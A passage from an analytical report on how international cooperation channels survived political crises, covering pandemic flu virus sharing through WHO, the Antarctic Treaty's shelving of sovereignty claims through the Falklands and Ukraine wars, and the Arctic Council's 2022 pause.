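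The legal dispute was about who owned the samples. Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that gives states authority over genetic resources on their territory. Developing countries had wanted that authority to stop foreign companies from profiting from their plants and traditional knowledge without paying. Fidler thought the convention was a poor fit because nobody in Indonesia had cultivated the bird flu virus and the aim was to get rid of it.

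The other side relied on the International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on outbreaks. A revised version came into force in June 2007 and requires states to give WHO "public health information" about dangerous events. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, said that countries that withheld the virus would be failing to meet the regulations, and the American delegation said they would be breaking the law. But a virus sample is not obviously "information", and the regulations never expressly require states to share samples. Fidler thought the better reading was that states had a duty to share them, though he set out the opposite reading at length. When Indonesia stopped sharing, the revised rules were not yet in force and the old ones did not cover influenza, so its position was at least plausible.

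On 23 May 2007, after last-minute negotiations, the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a resolution that recognised states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. It asked the director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile, draft standard terms for sharing viruses and, in a win for Indonesia, bring governments together to negotiate a fairer system.

### Why fairness broke the network

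In Haas's terms, the link between viruses and vaccines was substantive, because viruses were the raw material for vaccines. Indonesia's refusal to share them was therefore not retaliation for an unrelated act. A clause keeping outside disputes off the agenda would have been useless, because this dispute was about virus sharing itself.

The need for a shared vaccine did little to protect sample sharing because factories could not have made enough for most people. In 2006 the world's factories could make about 350 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine a year. Each dose covered three strains, so they could have made about 1.05 billion doses against a single pandemic strain. People with no immunity would probably have needed two doses each, so this would have covered roughly 525 million people, or 8 percent of the world's 6.6 billion. H5N1 vaccines also needed much more material per dose than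 seasonal ones, which would have cut the figure further. Rich countries had already signed contracts for early supplies. Indonesia had good reason to think it would be near the back of the queue, so it had little vaccine to lose by refusing to send samples.

Indonesia lost some protection by withholding its samples. Foreign laboratories used them to keep diagnostic tests accurate and to watch for dangerous mutations, and Indonesians would have been the first to suffer from one. But withholding a widely feared virus got the country far more attention than years of polite requests for vaccine.

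Supari then suggested in a 2008 book that rich countries might turn shared viruses into weapons, and she fought with Washington over a US Navy medical laboratory in Jakarta. By then the dispute was partly about national pride and distrust of the United States, but it had started from a grievance that many other developing countries shared.

The complaint proved justified in 2009, when a different flu virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic and governments with advance contracts received most of the early vaccine. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but the first arrived in January 2010, when the worst was over in many places.

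### The 2011 Framework

In May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It covers flu viruses that might cause a human pandemic, such as H5N1, but not seasonal flu. Its central tools are two standard material transfer agreements, contracts that set the terms on which a laboratory hands over biological material.

The first applies between laboratories inside the network. A laboratory that receives a virus may study it and pass it on to others in the network, but neither the sender nor the receiver should seek patents on the material. The receiver should involve scientists from the country of origin and credit them in publications.

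The second applies between WHO and anyone outside the network who wants the virus, above all vaccine makers. A company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must commit itself to at least two options from a list of six:

- give WHO at least 10 percent of its vaccine as it comes off the line in a pandemic;
- reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price;
- give WHO an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs;
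- reserve an agreed number of courses at an affordable price;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it to them, or to WHO, without royalties.

WHO can negotiate the 10 percent down to 5 or up to 20. A company that expects to make 200 million doses might promise to donate 20 million and to sell another 20 million cheaply. The promise covers a share of doses as the company produces them, so WHO does not have to wait, as it did in 2009, for companies to serve their richest customers first.

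Companies that use the network also pay WHO half the network's running costs each year. WHO put those costs at about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies together owe $28 million a year. In the early years, a tenth of the money paid for administration. WHO put 70% of the rest (about $17.6 million) toward preparing countries for a pandemic and 30% (about $7.6 million) into a reserve for responding to one.

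A country that provides a virus can trace where WHO's laboratories send it and obtain the candidate vaccine viruses made from it. It may get training or equipment for its own laboratories, and a claim on WHO's supply in a pandemic. The companies' obligations are set in specific quantities, but a country gets no fixed number of doses for each virus it provides. WHO distributes the benefits according to risk and need, so a country that sends hundreds of samples has no better claim than an equally vulnerable neighbour that sends none.

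This was a good answer to Indonesia's complaint, since it promises vaccine to the countries that supply the viruses. But no pandemic has yet tested the companies' promises, and a government might block exports from factories in its country. The Framework was also built around physical viruses, while companies can increasingly work from a genetic sequence alone and may never need to sign for a sample. Rourke writes that the Framework resolved the conflict only "ostensibly".

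### China and the H7N9 samples

H7N9, another bird flu, began infecting people in eastern China in early 2013. Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence at the end of March, and the US CDC had the virus itself by mid-April. Relations between the Chinese and US governments were fairly calm that year. By 2018 the virus had infected more than 1,500 people and killed about 600, with the largest wave in the winter of 2016.

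In August 2018 *The New York Times* reported that for more than a year Chinese authorities had not sent H7N9 samples that American government and university laboratories had asked for. The delay had begun a year before the first American tariffs aimed specifically at China took effect in July 2018. Commentators saw it as part of the trade war, which might have prolonged the delay but did not start it.

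China had withheld samples before when trade was not an issue. *Viral Sovereignty or Sequence Etiquette?*, an article on Asian flu science, points out that Chinese laboratories freely shared the genetic sequences of viruses even when they would not ship the viruses. Neither secrecy nor a wish to put pressure on Washington easily explains this, since sequences are useful to Americans too. China more likely wanted control over a valuable material and credit for the research done on it. Chinese scientists had complained in the previous decade that foreigners published work on their H5N1 viruses without acknowledging them.

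A laboratory can use a flu virus's genetic sequence to rebuild the important parts of the virus and start on a vaccine, but it needs the real virus, or a careful reconstruction, to measure how well the virus infects cells and resists drugs. CDC partly made up for the missing samples by making a candidate vaccine from a virus that a Hong Kong laboratory had isolated from a patient. China began vaccinating its poultry in the autumn of 2017, and human cases then nearly stopped, so the need for the samples became less urgent.

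Sharing of seasonal flu viruses continued. The Beijing centre stayed in the network throughout the trade war, and in February 2020, with tariffs still in place and Covid-19 spreading, WHO's panel chose a virus from Guangdong for the northern hemisphere's vaccine. American vaccine makers used the same strain. Viruses that might cause a pandemic are rarer and more valuable to whoever holds them, and governments seem to guard samples of them much more closely than the thousands of seasonal ones.

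### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives three reasons, all unrelated to influenza: WHO's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform, and its lack of independence from its members' political influence. On the last point, Trump said more bluntly that China owned and controlled the organisation.

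The United States first stopped funding WHO. It had paid an average of about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions, according to the US health department's fact sheet *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. WHO then had less to spend on shipping, and fewer viruses were shipped. Demetre Daskalakis, who ran CDC's centre for respiratory diseases until August 2025, told NPR that CDC had received only 427 flu samples from abroad between February and July, 60 percent fewer than a year earlier, which implies an earlier figure of about 1,070. The samples came from 12 countries, down 65 percent. CDC usually received about a dozen candidate vaccine viruses from the network, but by the end of August it had received two.

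Daskalakis and another former CDC official, Daniel Jernigan, thought that some countries were also wary of sending viruses to a laboratory that might not share its findings. Both had just resigned and were hardly neutral, but WHO confirmed that shipments to the other centres had also fallen. One weakness of the network was that it had relied on one government's general contribution to WHO to pay for couriers, so samples stayed in freezers even at laboratories in Africa and Asia that had no part in any dispute.

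The withdrawal took legal effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that the United States left $278 million in dues unpaid, and that WHO says the withdrawal is incomplete until the country pays. HHS announced that the United States had officially stopped participating in WHO's technical working groups. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, a doctors' association, predicted that this would end American participation in the flu network.

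Five weeks later, CDC scientists joined the strain meeting by video, while about 50 experts met in Istanbul. HHS told NPR that the scientists would give technical expertise and share data, and that this "does not change the U.S. position on withdrawing from the WHO". The statement works much like a shelving clause, except that the U.S. wrote it alone. The government kept the withdrawal it had promised voters and most of the technical benefit by not counting the meeting as participation in WHO.

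The United States contributed substantially. WHO's report on the meeting lists the directors of the Atlanta and Memphis centres as advisers alongside those of Beijing and Koltsovo. They attended as representatives of their institutions, not as individuals. Two of the recommended viruses came from Missouri and Pennsylvania. Vaccine makers could still order reference viruses from CDC and measuring materials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American vaccines. The meeting took place on schedule with the rival states present and produced a recommendation that manufacturers could use, so the channel stayed open.

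The channel was still weaker. WHO said in February that shipments had fallen slightly and had since resumed, but Jernigan told NPR's *Why it's a bit surprising that the U.S. is attending* (2026) that things were not back to normal. Jernigan also worried that a delegation attending by video would have less influence than CDC had traditionally had in the room, and that other countries would have no incentive to choose viruses that matched American outbreaks. The Missouri and Pennsylvania strains suggest that American outbreaks were not yet being overlooked.

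For the next meeting, in September 2026, WHO invited representatives of the collaborating centres as usual (WHO, 2026). On 25 September it recommended the same strains for the southern hemisphere, including the two American ones. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* does not mention whether CDC took part. The American strains are weaker evidence this time, because the panel was keeping viruses it had already chosen in February.

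American regulators still rely on WHO's work. In October 2025, nine months into the country's one-year notice of withdrawal from WHO, the papers the FDA prepared for its vaccine advisers included WHO's recommendations in full. The FDA doesn't have to follow them, but if its strain list differed from everyone else's, manufacturers would have to make two vaccines.

The government's choice fits a comparison of political gain and risk. Leaving WHO won approval from voters who blamed the organization for the pandemic, and few of those voters had heard of the strain meeting. Skipping the meeting would have won almost no further approval, and it risked a bad flu season for which critics could have blamed the administration. A smaller country with no collaborating centre might have found it harder to leave WHO and keep its seat at the meeting. The United States could do both, partly because the other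 laboratories also wanted CDC's viruses and testing.

### The pathogen access annex

Indonesia's argument has since spread beyond flu. *Sovereignty, sanctions, and data sharing under international law* (Rourke, Eccleston-Turner and Switzer, 2022) describes pathogen samples and data as bargaining chips in a worldwide argument over who gets what in a pandemic. During Covid-19, rich countries again bought most of the early vaccine. WHO's members then negotiated a Pandemic Agreement and adopted it on 20 May 2025. The United States had left the talks by then.

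The members postponed the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. It would extend something like the 2011 bargain to other pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Manufacturers in the system would set aside 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests for WHO and donate at least half of that. Countries cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

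Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the rival plans from the African states and the European Union that negotiators discussed in July. Both plans include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. They differ over where to keep samples and data, who may use them, and when users start to owe something in return. Sequences are the most difficult part, because companies can download them anonymously from an open database, and requiring users to identify themselves would make the database less open.

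The contracts are also in dispute. More than 80 countries, many of them African, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. They want the annex to contain the full terms, so that no company can negotiate out of them later. Others want it to set only minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer, which would be quicker to agree on but easier to weaken.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that the September session also ended without consensus, though delegates described the mood as calm. The draft still included a note about possibly excluding influenza viruses from its definition of pathogens with pandemic potential, which would leave flu under the 2011 Framework. The negotiators met again in November and reaffirmed that they would finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member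 States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

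## The Antarctic Treaty: a sovereignty dispute set aside in law

The governments that wrote the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 disagreed about who owned land in Antarctica, and they agreed to leave the question unsettled. Britain, Argentina and Chile all claimed the same stretch of coast and had sent warships there. Britain and Argentina have since fought a war, and Russia has invaded Ukraine, but these four countries all still belong to the treaty and vote at its meetings.

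### Three claims to one peninsula

Most Antarctic claims are wedges of longitude that narrow towards the South Pole. Britain claims the wedge from 20° to 80° west, Argentina from 25° to 74°, and Chile from 53° to 90°. Argentina's wedge lies entirely inside Britain's. All three claim the area between 53° and 74°, which contains nearly all of the Antarctic Peninsula, the part of the continent that ships can reach most easily.

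Argentina has run a weather station in the South Orkney Islands since 1904. Britain claimed the region in 1908 as a dependency of the Falkland Islands, which Argentina also claimed. *El 'Problema Antártico' y el Tratado Antártico* (Fontana, 2021) recounts what followed from an Argentine perspective. In 1942 an Argentine naval expedition put up flags and other marks of ownership. The crew of a British warship replaced them with British ones the next January, and the Argentines took those down a few weeks later. In 1944 Britain secretly set up permanent bases, citing German raiders as the reason. Fontana doubts that explanation because the bases had no radar or heavy weapons, stood where the Argentine markers had been, and continued to grow in number after Germany's defeat.

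In February 1948 President Juan Perón sent eight large warships and more than 3,000 men to Deception Island, near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, where they anchored. Britain rushed a cruiser from South Africa to meet them, and the US State Department feared a war, but the Argentine ships had gone by the time the cruiser arrived. From 1949 Argentina, Britain and Chile promised each other every year not to send warships south of 60°S except on routine voyages, but landing parties still clashed. At Hope Bay in 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party that had come to rebuild a base. A year later British marines pulled down Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island and arrested two Argentines.

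Nobody lived on this land or had found anything there worth mining, but the governments were collecting evidence to support their claims to it. In international law, a state that wants title to empty territory has to act as its owner, and a rival that doesn't object may weaken its own claim. So when one government built a hut, its rivals had reason to protest, demolish it or build one of their own.

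The Cold War added a second worry. Beck argues in *Fifty years on* that each bloc cared less about using Antarctica than about keeping the other from using it. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised nobody's claim and reserved the right to make their own. Beck quotes John Heap, who handled polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years and attributed the treaty largely to "fear of chaos" over the claims. The twelve countries had also just worked together there during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, on the understanding that research would not affect anyone's claim. They were also lucky to sign on 1 December 1959, five months before the U-2 incident wrecked relations between Washington and Moscow.

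### The working articles

The treaty applies south of 60° south. Scully, in *The Evolution of the Antarctic Treaty System*, calls it a limited-purpose agreement. Five of its fourteen articles contain most of its important provisions.

- Article I allows only peaceful use. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but countries may send soldiers and military equipment to support research.
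- Article III commits members to exchange research plans, scientists and results as far as is practicable.
- Article IV sets the territorial claims aside.
- Article VII lets each voting member send inspectors to any station, installation or unloading ship, at any time.
- Article IX provides for regular meetings, where the voting members, which the treaty calls Consultative Parties, recommend measures to their governments.

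Under the first part of Article IV, a country that signs the treaty does not give up or weaken its claim, or commit itself to recognising anyone else's. Under the second, nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and no one may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Suppose Argentina builds a weather station on land that Britain also claims. Before the treaty, a court might have taken the station as a sign that Argentina governed the area, and British silence as acceptance. Under Article IV, the station neither strengthens Argentina's claim nor weakens Britain's, so Britain can ignore it, visit it, or use its weather data. A British geologist can also fly on an Argentine aircraft without affecting Britain's claim. If the treaty ended, each country's claim would stand as it did when the treaty took effect in June 1961.

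The treaty's shelving clause removes the legal reward for asserting a claim but not the political one, and governments have not entirely trusted it. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its base at Hope Bay, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born in Antarctica. The birth had no legal effect, but it made good publicity at home and might have been of some use if the treaty ever collapsed.

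Members host the treaty meetings in English alphabetical order, according to *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System*, an official handbook, so nobody has to choose a host. India, Italy and Japan hosted the last three, and South Korea is next. Russia's turn should come in the early 2030s, which could be awkward. The treaty had no secretariat for its first 43 years, partly because of the sovereignty dispute it sets aside. Argentina wanted the office in Buenos Aires, and Britain refused until 2001.

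### The Falklands War

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982 and took South Georgia the next day, capturing British Antarctic Survey staff along with a party of marines. The survey had more stations farther south, inside both the treaty area and Argentina's claim, and the British government feared for them. In a telegram titled *Falkland Islands: Antarctic Dimension*, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) asked the British embassy in Washington to raise the danger with the Americans. On 8 April the embassy asked the State Department to get an assurance from Argentina that it would leave the stations alone.

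Ministers cited the treaty when MPs asked about defending the territory. Hansard (1982), Parliament's official record, records that on 7 April a defence minister answered a request for extra protection by pointing out that Article I prohibited military measures and bound Argentina too. The next day, the foreign secretary, Francis Pym, said that inspections supported the view that Argentina was observing the treaty.

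The State Department assessed the danger in *Political Implications of Argentine Military Activity in the Antarctic* (1982), a secret memorandum that reached the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, on 14 April. It drew on a 1981 study in which the CIA thought Argentina was perhaps more likely than any other country to abandon the treaty if someone threatened its position in Antarctica. The Argentine military ran all but one of the country's eight permanent stations there and had an all-weather airstrip that could take large transport aircraft.

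Even so, the State Department thought Argentina most unlikely to start hostilities in Antarctica unless Britain did. If the two navies fought around the Falklands, it put the chance of some Argentine action farther south at no more than one in ten. Its reasons were these:

- The other members, the Soviet Union included, would strongly oppose an attack.
- Seizing the British stations would bring no military advantage, and under Article IV it would do nothing for Argentina's claim.
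- The world would condemn an attack on unarmed scientists much more widely than it had condemned the invasion of the Falklands.
- Argentina would wreck an arrangement that it had helped to negotiate and that was working out favourable rules on fish and minerals.

The State Department's one exception was that Argentina might look for any chance to strike back if it suffered major naval losses and casualties. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people. This was the kind of loss the Americans had worried about most, but Argentina still left the British stations alone. One case cannot show whether the estimate was right.

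British officials also had to consider whether the treaty still applied between the two countries. War can suspend some treaties between the states fighting it, though neither side had declared war. The FCO's *Antarctic Treaty*, a three-page minute by its deputy legal adviser, covered the "effect of a state of war with Argentina" and reached the prime minister's office on 30 April. The government continued to treat the treaty as binding. On 8 June, six days before the Argentine surrender, the Foreign Office minister Cranley Onslow told MPs that the treaty remained in force indefinitely and that its voting members were in regular contact, as Hansard records under the heading *Antarctic Treaty*.

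Treaty members continued to meet during the Falklands War. A new commission on fishing and wildlife in the Southern Ocean, which they had created by a separate convention, held its first meeting in Hobart, Australia, from 25 May to 11 June 1982, while British troops were fighting in the Falklands. Talks on rules for Antarctic mining opened in Wellington on 14 June, the day the Argentine forces surrendered, and polar scientists met in Leningrad three weeks later. Diplomats who worked on the treaty like to recall British and Argentine delegates sitting at the same table that winter. The treaty's main forum met only every two years and was not due to meet in 1982, so it was not tested during the fighting. Both countries later approved every recommendation of its next meeting, in September 1983.

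The mining talks lasted six years and produced a convention in 1988. It never took effect, because Australia and France turned against it, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead.

### Distance, winter and low stakes

All the fighting took place north of 60° south. The *Belgrano* sank about 500 kilometres north of that line, and the Falklands are much farther from it. A sceptic could say that the treaty kept the peace in a place where nobody wanted to fight. Sea ice closes most of the Antarctic coast between April and June, both navies were busy elsewhere, and there were no inhabitants to liberate. When people suggested extending the treaty to the Falklands, the FCO replied in *Future of the Dependent Territories* (1983) that it was geared to land without a permanent population and would not help the islanders.

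But the land was just as remote and empty in 1948 and 1952, when the same two countries sent fleets and fired warning shots. Those incidents happened in the southern summer, so winter may explain why nothing happened in June 1982, but it cannot explain why nothing happened the following December, when ships could get through again and Argentina had still not agreed that hostilities were over. An MP asked that month why the government was letting 132 Argentine military personnel stay in British Antarctic Territory. According to Hansard, Onslow replied that removing them would breach the treaty, because Article I allowed military personnel for peaceful purposes and there was no evidence of any other purpose.

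Britain did capture an Argentine outpost just outside the treaty area. In late 1976 Argentina had landed on Southern Thule, an uninhabited island that Britain claimed, about 60 kilometres north of the treaty line, and set up what it called a scientific station, with up to 50 "technicians". Britain protested quietly and kept the matter from the public until 1978, according to History News Network's *National Archives*. A British naval force took the station's surrender on 20 June 1982, in midwinter. Neither winter nor distance protected the Argentines there, since Southern Thule is farther from the Falklands than the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula is.

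The two cases are not a perfect match, because the Thule station was new and, in British eyes, illegal, while some of the Argentine stations in Antarctica were older than the British ones. Britain also regarded Thule as part of the territory it had just fought for. But it could separate that territory from Antarctica only because of the treaty. Britain governed its Antarctic land as part of the Falkland Islands Dependencies until 1962, when it made everything south of 60° a separate territory. Twenty years later Onslow could say, in the April Hansard, that the Falklands dispute had no legal implications for Britain's Antarctic claim.

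Low stakes probably explain why rivals were willing to sign the treaty and why they found it easy to obey in 1982, but not why their behaviour changed after 1959. That change owes more to Article IV, under which occupying a hut no longer strengthened a government's claim to the land.

### Russia and Ukraine at the same table

Ukraine became a voting member in 2004. It runs Vernadsky station, which it bought from Britain for one pound in 1996, on land that Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim. Russia, also a voting member, has been trying to conquer Ukraine since February 2022, but this time the two countries at war have no dispute over Antarctica.

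The first Antarctic Treaty meeting after Russia's invasion of Ukraine opened in Berlin in May 2022. Some 448 delegates registered, 104 of them taking part online, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *XLIV Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2022). Russia sent an official from its embassy, and the rest of its delegation joined by video. The Associated Press reported in *No warmth for Russia at diplomatic conference on Antarctica* that the German official who opened the meeting told the Russians directly that sitting down with them had not been an easy decision.

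When the Russian representative spoke, the Ukrainian delegation and those of 25 other countries left the room, according to Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center. They returned afterwards, so the walkout worked as a small partial suspension. Delegates also condemned the invasion in the strongest terms in the meeting's record. Fedchuk, Cheberkus and Zherebchuk (2022), in *Russian aggression against Ukraine*, call this a break with almost 60 years of avoiding controversy in such reports. They worked for the Ukrainian programme and hoped for more, expecting Russia's isolation to spread to the treaty's other bodies and to joint projects.

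Some joint projects did stop. In August 2026 Russia's embassy in New Zealand told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the two countries' joint statement on Antarctic cooperation was still formally in force but no longer relevant, and that logistical restrictions had affected the Russian expedition. A country can easily drop a bilateral arrangement like this one, but the yearly meeting has been much harder to disrupt.

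By the time delegates met in Helsinki in 2023, a Russian missile strike had damaged the offices of Ukraine's Antarctic programme. A declaration on climate change split the meeting in two. Japanese observers saw the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, as a return to normal. Their field report, Kobe University's *46 ATCM現地調査報告* (2024), says there was no such split, but compares the mood to the damp of a city at the start of the monsoon, because Chinese and Russian objections had left few notable results.

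The Kochi meeting did adopt 17 new or revised management plans for protected areas and decided to write a framework for regulating tourism, the Indian news site ThePrint reported. In 2025 some 450 delegates registered for the meeting in Milan, which again adopted measures. At Hiroshima in May 2026 members created two protected areas, revised the plans for thirteen more, and recommended that governments make fuller use of their shared system for reporting their activities in Antarctica. They also welcomed an American report on that January's inspections of stations belonging to Australia, China, India and Russia. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists these results in its *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). American inspectors therefore visited a Russian station during the fourth year of the war in Ukraine, and Russia took part in the meeting that discussed their findings.

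Ukraine proposed one of the protected areas approved at Hiroshima. It covers five sites with mosses and bird colonies in Collins Bay, near Vernadsky station, according to the Odessa Journal's *Antarctic Treaty backing for Ukraine-led protected sites*. Russia could have blocked it by objecting but did not. Russia had nothing to gain from Collins Bay, and Ukraine could have responded by objecting to Russian proposals.

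The channel stayed open by this report's test. The meetings took place every year from 2022 to 2026 with both Russia and Ukraine taking part, and they kept producing technical decisions. The decisions were fairly minor, though, and protected areas are the easiest case because a management plan takes effect 90 days after the meeting unless a member objects. Most other binding measures need the formal approval of every voting member's government. By 2001, governments had not unanimously approved any set of recommendations adopted since 1981.

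### What one country can stop

Members decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if nobody formally objects. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, notes that this gives each of the 29 voting members a veto in practice. The rule also kept Russia in the meetings after its invasion of Ukraine, because the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member and its members cannot add one without Russia's agreement. The Arctic Council, by contrast, stopped meeting within days of the invasion when its other members refused to attend.

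Membership decisions show the drawback of requiring unanimous consent. A country may vote once it does substantial research in Antarctica, joins the 1991 environmental protocol, and gets the consent of every country that already votes. Belarus applied in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Ukraine has blocked Belarus, which supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia and China have objected to Canada. Ferrada describes this as linkage, because opposition to one applicant made opposition to the other more likely, although the applications were unrelated.

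The objections to Canada are partly tactical and partly substantive. Canada has no Antarctic station and no fully developed national programme, and the treaty does not say how much research is enough. The objections to Belarus were partly political, but members also doubted that its research was visible or accessible to others. Shibata (2024) noted that the report of the Kochi meeting, which members also had to agree on, would give both politics and the quality of the science as reasons for refusing Belarus. According to Ferrada, the report's mention of "current political circumstances" was the first time that the geopolitical dispute had appeared in the record as a reason.

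In 2026 Türkiye also applied for a vote. Japan, as host, urged members to judge each country on its merits. By the Ukrainian account, India replied that all the applicants were equally deserving, so members should admit all or none. The members admitted none. Yevhen Dykyi, who heads Ukraine's Antarctic centre, compared the all-or-none approach to the tactics of terrorist regimes and complained that some countries were abusing their veto. But two years earlier his centre had announced with satisfaction that Ukraine had blocked Belarus, a Russian ally that might have gained a vote if Ukraine had had no veto.

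Some blocked decisions are unrelated to the war. The news agency Jiji reported in *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* that an overwhelming majority at Hiroshima wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species because the sea ice on which it breeds is shrinking, but China and Russia opposed the proposal. It had failed three years in a row by 2024, according to *ATCM 2024- Closing Press Release* (2024) from ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups.

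The commission that first met in Hobart during the Falklands War is stuck in the same way. Its October 2026 meeting ended without agreement on a new marine reserve or on new rules for catching krill, the small crustaceans that penguins, seals and whales eat (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). The western side of the Antarctic Peninsula is among the places left unprotected (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*). Argentina and Chile, whose claims overlap there, had drafted the proposal to protect it together. The ten years of failure began well before the invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot be the main cause. Bad relations do not rule out agreement either, since Russia consented to the last big reserve, in the Ross Sea, in 2016, two years after it annexed Crimea.

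Requiring consensus does the most damage when a rule has an end date, because any member can block its renewal. The commission lets boats catch 620,000 tonnes of krill a year in the South Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean. An additional rule spread the catch out by capping the amount taken around the Peninsula at 155,000 tonnes, a quarter of the total. That rule lapsed in 2024 when China and Russia would not agree to renew it. The overall limit stayed in place, but the whole 620,000 tonnes could now come from around the Peninsula, where the penguins feed. At the Milan meeting in 2025, several members expressed concern that the lapse had led to the highest krill catch in the region for decades, according to minutes quoted by Daily Maverick (2026), a South African news site.

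The same veto protects rules that have no end date. The treaty runs indefinitely, although journalists and even some of its negotiators used to believe that it would expire in 1991. Until 2048, the ban on mining can be lifted only if every voting member agrees. The Russian survey ship *Karpinsky* has visited the Weddell Sea several times since 2011 and has done much of its work in and around the sedimentary basins of East Antarctica, according to the Wilson Center, an American research institute. A 2020 document by the Russian geological company Rosgeo, written to assess the oil and gas prospects of the Antarctic shelf, gives a figure of 510 billion barrels. Russia cannot lift the ban on its own, because any of the other 28 voting members can refuse. If it broke the ban, other members could send inspectors.

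Belarus, Canada and Türkiye can try again in May 2027, when members meet in Incheon, South Korea. Colombia will join them, because a procedural problem kept its application off the agenda at Hiroshima. Any voting member will again be able to refuse any or all of the four.

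## Channels that closed, and what the comparison shows

The features that Pugwash, the flu network and the Antarctic Treaty share explain very little about why all three lasted through several crises if the channels that closed had the same features. The Arctic Council is the best test of this. In March 2022 all its other members stopped meeting with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, but less than twelve weeks later several of the same governments met with Russia to discuss Antarctica.

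### The Arctic Council pause

The eight countries with Arctic territory set up the Arctic Council by a declaration in 1996. It deals with environmental protection and sustainable development but not military security, and six Indigenous organisations have seats at its meetings. In early 2022 its six working groups were running almost 130 projects. Russia had held the chair since May 2021.

The council had already kept working through one crisis over Ukraine. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Canada, which held the chair, still hosted meetings in Yellowknife that March with Russians present, according to Cryopolitics' *Arctic Council hits pause on 25 years of cooperation* (2022). Canada's main protest was to skip working-group meetings in Moscow the following month. David Balton, a former head of the American delegation, points out in Ophaug's *Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together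 again?* (2026) that the United States and Russia jointly led the negotiation of all three binding agreements to come out of the council, at times when the two countries "had problems with each other". The last of these agreements, on scientific cooperation, dates from 2017.

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the seven other members of the Arctic Council announced that they would not travel to Russia for meetings and were pausing their participation in all council meetings. They still affirmed the council's "enduring value" in their *Joint Statement on Arctic Council Cooperation following Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). Russia replied that Arctic cooperation should be kept separate from tensions elsewhere, and continued its chairmanship programme within Russia.

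In June the seven restarted only the projects without Russian participation, about half of the total. Russia handed the chair to Norway in May 2023 at a short online meeting. According to *Arctic Council advances resumption of project level work*, from the International Arctic Science Committee (IASC), all eight agreed that August to let the working groups make decisions in writing, and in February 2024 to let them meet online. That same February, Russia stopped paying its contributions until "real work" resumed. In 2025, when Denmark took the chair, the council approved its first new projects since the invasion.

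The Arctic Council has not recovered much further. *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (Balton and Haig, 2026) reports that the Western members still refuse any political-level contact with Russia in the council, and that the ban on meeting in person has greatly hampered project work. Balton wants to revive the council, so he has some reason to stress the damage, but Russian sources describe it in similar terms. When the council turned thirty in September 2026, the newspaper Kommersant called much of its activity frozen. In December the Russian state agency Sputnik quoted Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at a Moscow university, who thought substantive dialogue was very unlikely to restart soon and that this was not Russia's fault.

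### Same invasion, opposite poles

All eight Arctic Council members are parties to the Antarctic Treaty, and five of them vote there: Finland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. People have attributed the different outcomes to the two bodies' legal forms, Russia's chairmanship, the prospect of meeting on Russian soil, the consensus rule and what each side stood to lose.

Koivurova and Shibata (2023), in *Russia's aggression against Ukraine and "Arctic exceptionalism"*, tested the legal explanation by interviewing officials anonymously and checking which forums had kept meeting. They expected forums founded on treaties to do better than those founded on declarations. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can suspend a treaty towards one member if that member has seriously broken that treaty. If Norway wanted to exclude Russia from the 1973 agreement on polar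 bears, it could not rely on the invasion, which broke a different and far more important rule. It would have to show that Russia had violated the polar bear agreement, and would normally need the other parties to agree. The Arctic Council rests on a declaration, so this law did not prevent the other seven members from boycotting its meetings.

Ten parties, including Russia, China and the United States, have a treaty against unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. They met online on 31 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and one participant said that things went on "as if nothing has happened". They met in person in South Korea that November and agreed on their rules of procedure.

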